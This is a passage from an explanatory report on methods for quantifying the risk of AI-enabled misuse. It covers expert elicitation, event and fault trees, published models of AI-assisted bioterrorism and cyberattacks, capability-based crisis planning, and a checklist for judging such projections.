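The LEAP forecast of 3.4 hours may be another example. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, that rate gives 3.4 hours on 31 December, the same as the median expert's answer. METR's later doubling time of 89 days would have given about 11 hours. The match could be a coincidence, and METR calculated both rates for a 50% success rate, not 80%. But if many experts extended the older trend, their forecast was a projection using the slowest available rate.

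The experts' longer forecast was slower than that trend. The seven-month rate would take the horizon to eight hours by September 2027, whereas the median expert gave even odds of reaching it by 2030. The experts must have expected progress to slow down or allowed for something that the trend leaves out. Elicitation can add the most when experts depart from a trend and explain why, because an assessor can then check the explanation.

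Shared information also makes a large panel less reliable than its size suggests. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n people is worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of the 84 specialists in weapons and cyberattacks had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their combined estimate would be about as accurate as that of three independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about as accurate as that of nine. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but experts who read the same papers and then see one another's answers in a Delphi study probably make related mistakes. Recruiting another hundred people from the same field would narrow the published confidence interval but do almost nothing to reduce the errors they share.

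## How can the three methods be combined into one assessment?

Assessors usually combine projection, scenarios and expert judgement in a quantitative risk model, which breaks an attack into steps and estimates each one. A scenario provides the sequence of steps, in which someone decides to attack, acquires the means, gets past the defences and causes harm on some scale. Measured trends provide inputs such as the price of a drone or an AI system's test score. Where there are no data on a step's probability, experts estimate it, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The formula behind the drone estimates is a simple risk model, but it starts after the attacker has bought the drones.

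### Event trees and fault trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1975 American study of reactor accidents with the first large-scale use of the two standard diagrams for such models.

An event tree works forwards from a single event, such as a burst pipe or an attempted attack. It splits wherever something can succeed or fail, and each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

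A fault tree works backwards from a single outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Causes that must all occur meet at an AND gate, where the assessor multiplies their probabilities. Causes that are each sufficient meet at an OR gate. For two independent causes, A and B, the chance of at least one is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If a group has a 6% chance of making what it needs and a 4% chance of stealing it, and can try both, its chance of getting it is 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.0024, or about 9.8%. If it can try only one, its best chance is 6%.

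### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Capable groups make 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years. Each has a 0.1 chance of acquiring the means, then a 0.2 chance of getting past defences, then a 0.01 chance of causing harm on a catastrophic scale. The yearly rate of catastrophes is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00004

That is once in 25,000 years. Suppose the chance of acquiring the means rises to 0.4 because prices fall. The event tree gives these yearly rates for each outcome.

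| Outcome of an attempt | Acquisition at 0.1 | Acquisition at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group never acquires the means | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Defences stop the attack | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Attack succeeds, but harm is limited | 0.00396 | 0.01584 |
| Catastrophe | 0.00004 | 0.00016 |

The trend quadruples the risk, to one catastrophe in 6,250 years. But the 0.01 in the last step is a guess, because nobody has data on how often an attack becomes a catastrophe. The next table uses values from 0.001 to 0.05.

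| Chance of reaching catastrophic scale | Acquisition at 0.1 | Acquisition at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 0.000016 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00016 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |

The guess for the last step changes the answer fiftyfold, and the trend changes it only fourfold. An assessor who ignored the trend but chose 0.05 for the last step would report a higher risk than one who included the trend and kept 0.01, and better price data can't settle that disagreement.

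This matters to anyone who has to compare the result with a fixed limit. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Before the trend is applied, the attack would be included if the last factor were 0.01 but not if it were 0.001. The factor's value matters less to an official who only needs to know whether the danger is growing, since the trend quadruples the risk in every row.

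The tree also predicts the rate of foiled attacks, which people could observe. Defences would stop an attack about once in 60 years before the trend and once in 16 years after it. If attempts occur independently, two or more foiled attacks in a decade would be about 12 times as likely at the higher acquisition rate, so they would be good evidence that acquiring the means had become easier.

AI could affect several steps at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a shorter chain of attempt rate, success rate and severity, and considers whether AI help with planning would produce more attempts or more successes. In the example, if AI also doubled the number of attempts, the final rate would double to 0.00032. But an assessor who mistakenly counts the same help in two steps will overstate the risk.

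### A published model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He combines six inputs:

- the number of people in each of three groups with different scientific training;
- the share who could do the laboratory work;
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
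- the share who would try in a given year;
- the share of attempts that would become epidemics;
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

He draws on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. He then estimates the risk if AI passed two thresholds: enabling another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and giving planning help that an expert panel judged satisfactory. The model is conditional on AI passing these thresholds, so an assessor needs a separate forecast of when that might happen.

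Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, and all the figures assume no further safeguards.

| Estimate | Before the thresholds | After both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
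| Righetti, deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

As in the invented example, the uncertainty is larger than the effect being studied. Righetti's central probability is about seven times as high with AI, but his range for the risk without AI spans a factor of 70.

Righetti calls the death figures expected deaths, which normally means an average, but the 2,000 is the median of his simulations. If the results follow a lognormal curve, as products of uncertain factors often do, a median of 2,000 with that range implies an average of about 8,000. The average is higher because a few simulations have enormous death tolls, which barely affect the median.

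The reviewers' agreement is only partly reassuring, because they had seen Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to his numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its biosecurity panel directly for a probability and found a similar increase, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But its question covered human-caused epidemics generally, and the two results aren't fully independent because the institute also helped run Righetti's survey.

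### From test scores to cyberattacks

Righetti's model treats AI progress as two thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead links risk to scores on two hacking tests, so an assessor can enter each new result. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, and for each kind it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the financial damage.

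They first estimated each factor without useful AI, mainly from incident data. For one kind of ransomware attack, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts what each factor would be if a model could complete a particular test task. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round, and only nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. For the other eight attacks, they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

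With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of the nine attacks. It fell for the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the average. These two decreases probably reflect the method more than any real drop in danger. On the ransomware attack, the human experts predicted far larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

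Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also leave out new defences and assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Because they measure harm in dollars, their results can't be compared directly with a threshold based on deaths.

When a risk increases sharply, financial models can still show how far the damage would be from catastrophic. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a pilot survey on what would happen if AI made elite hacking ability widely available. In that scenario, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, but $10 billion is a thousandth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold for a catastrophe.

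### What the 2026 workshop found

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Several of its authors also worked on the cyberattack models and so have reason to favour the approach, which makes the faults they list in it more believable.

They argue that most current work doesn't measure risk. Companies test whether an AI system has a dangerous capability, but these tests don't show how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, don't estimate those quantities either. People often write scenarios and calculate probabilities in separate projects, so they don't estimate how likely the scenarios are, and they calculate probabilities for whatever events have data. Regulators therefore can't tell how much a safeguard lowers the risk.

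Risk models would help with this, but one problem is deep uncertainty, in which experts disagree about how events could unfold as well as about the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, an official can still choose between the safeguards. Weather forecasters similarly combine models and give more weight to those with better track records. Nobody has such records for catastrophic misuse, and several models can produce the same result because they share a mistake.

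Dependence between factors is another problem. Most modellers assume there is none, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so ten factors have 45 pairs.

The invented chain shows how much this can change the result. Suppose one group in ten is expert, with a 0.55 chance of acquiring the means and a 0.65 chance of getting past defences. The other nine have chances of 0.05 and 0.15. The averages across all groups are still 0.1 and 0.2. But more than half of the groups that acquire the means are expert, so their average chance of getting past defences is 0.425. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.000085 a year, more than double the original 0.00004. An assessor can avoid the error by asking experts about the groups that have completed the previous step, as Murray and colleagues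 did, instead of about groups in general.

Validation is the hardest problem because no AI-enabled catastrophe has occurred to check these risk models against, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of a risk model. For example, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial comes close to measuring Righetti's laboratory threshold. This small trial gives no evidence that mid-2025 AI models had passed the threshold, and it can't test his estimates of how many people would attempt an attack.

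The workshop participants also thought that many current models give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover few of the many possible scenarios. Separate models miss the interactions between harms that Bales describes. The estimate for any one scenario can still be too high, particularly if the modeller assumes that defenders never adapt.

### Planning by capability instead of probability

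Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues propose supplementing this ranking by working out what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. This was roughly the right danger, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

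The method starts with a broad set of scenarios for four kinds of threat, including AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks. Planners vary three features of each threat, such as whether someone intends the harm, so that the scenarios differ. They then list capabilities, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, they judge whether each capability would help, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects.

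A government then chooses a rule, such as "helps without doing serious harm", and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability meets it. It can do this without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems in use. They treat these results as illustrations.

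The method still depends on judgements about which scenarios to include. It counts every scenario equally, so adding more of one kind raises the priority of the capabilities they need. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that 12 of 15 official American planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. Their method gives only a rough order of priorities, so a regulator can't use it to decide how to divide money between drones and engineered pathogens. It is most useful for cheap measures that help in many crises, such as deciding in advance which agency would lead.

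### Whether to produce a number

Estimating risk as a number helps people see where they disagree, which is the best argument for doing it. Two experts who both call an attack "unlikely" may have probabilities in mind that differ a hundredfold, and a model can help them find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about their chance of success. Numbers also let officials compare a safeguard's cost with its effect. Righetti estimates that crossing both thresholds would add 12,000 deaths a year, or about 100 billion dollars in harm, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

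Supporters also cite nuclear power. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, and they don't face an attacker who adapts when defences improve.

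Critics doubt that breaking a risk into parts makes the answer more accurate. A commenter discussing *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong asked whether the result would be any better than asking experts to estimate the yearly damage directly. He added that attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and that heavy losses would push defenders to improve. More detail can also make a guess look like a measurement, and readers may repeat the central figure without its range.

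On balance, an assessor should give a numerical estimate, provided that it appears with its range and the factor that accounts for most of that range. Officials have to divide their budgets anyway, and without a number nobody can check the probabilities they have in mind. But the published models are better suited to comparing safeguards than to deciding whether a risk falls below a fixed limit, because their ranges can easily extend both above and below that limit.

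### A checklist for projections

Anyone reading or writing a projection can ask the same few questions. The right-hand column gives the answers for Aguirre's estimate that a drone swarm could kill 100,000 people for $40 million.

| Item | Question | Aguirre's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How much harm counts as a catastrophe? | 100,000 deaths, a tenth of Maas and colleagues' threshold |
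| Bottleneck | What would the attacker run out of first? | Possibly explosives, which the calculation includes only in the price of each drone |
| Adaptation | How would people respond during and after the first attack? | The success rate stays at 50% throughout |
| Actor | Who could do this, and why would they choose this method? | Any buyer with 40 million dollars |
| Horizon | By what date? | The near future, with no year |
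| Observation | What would change the verdict? | A measured success rate far from 50%, or evidence that a group could arm 200,000 drones |
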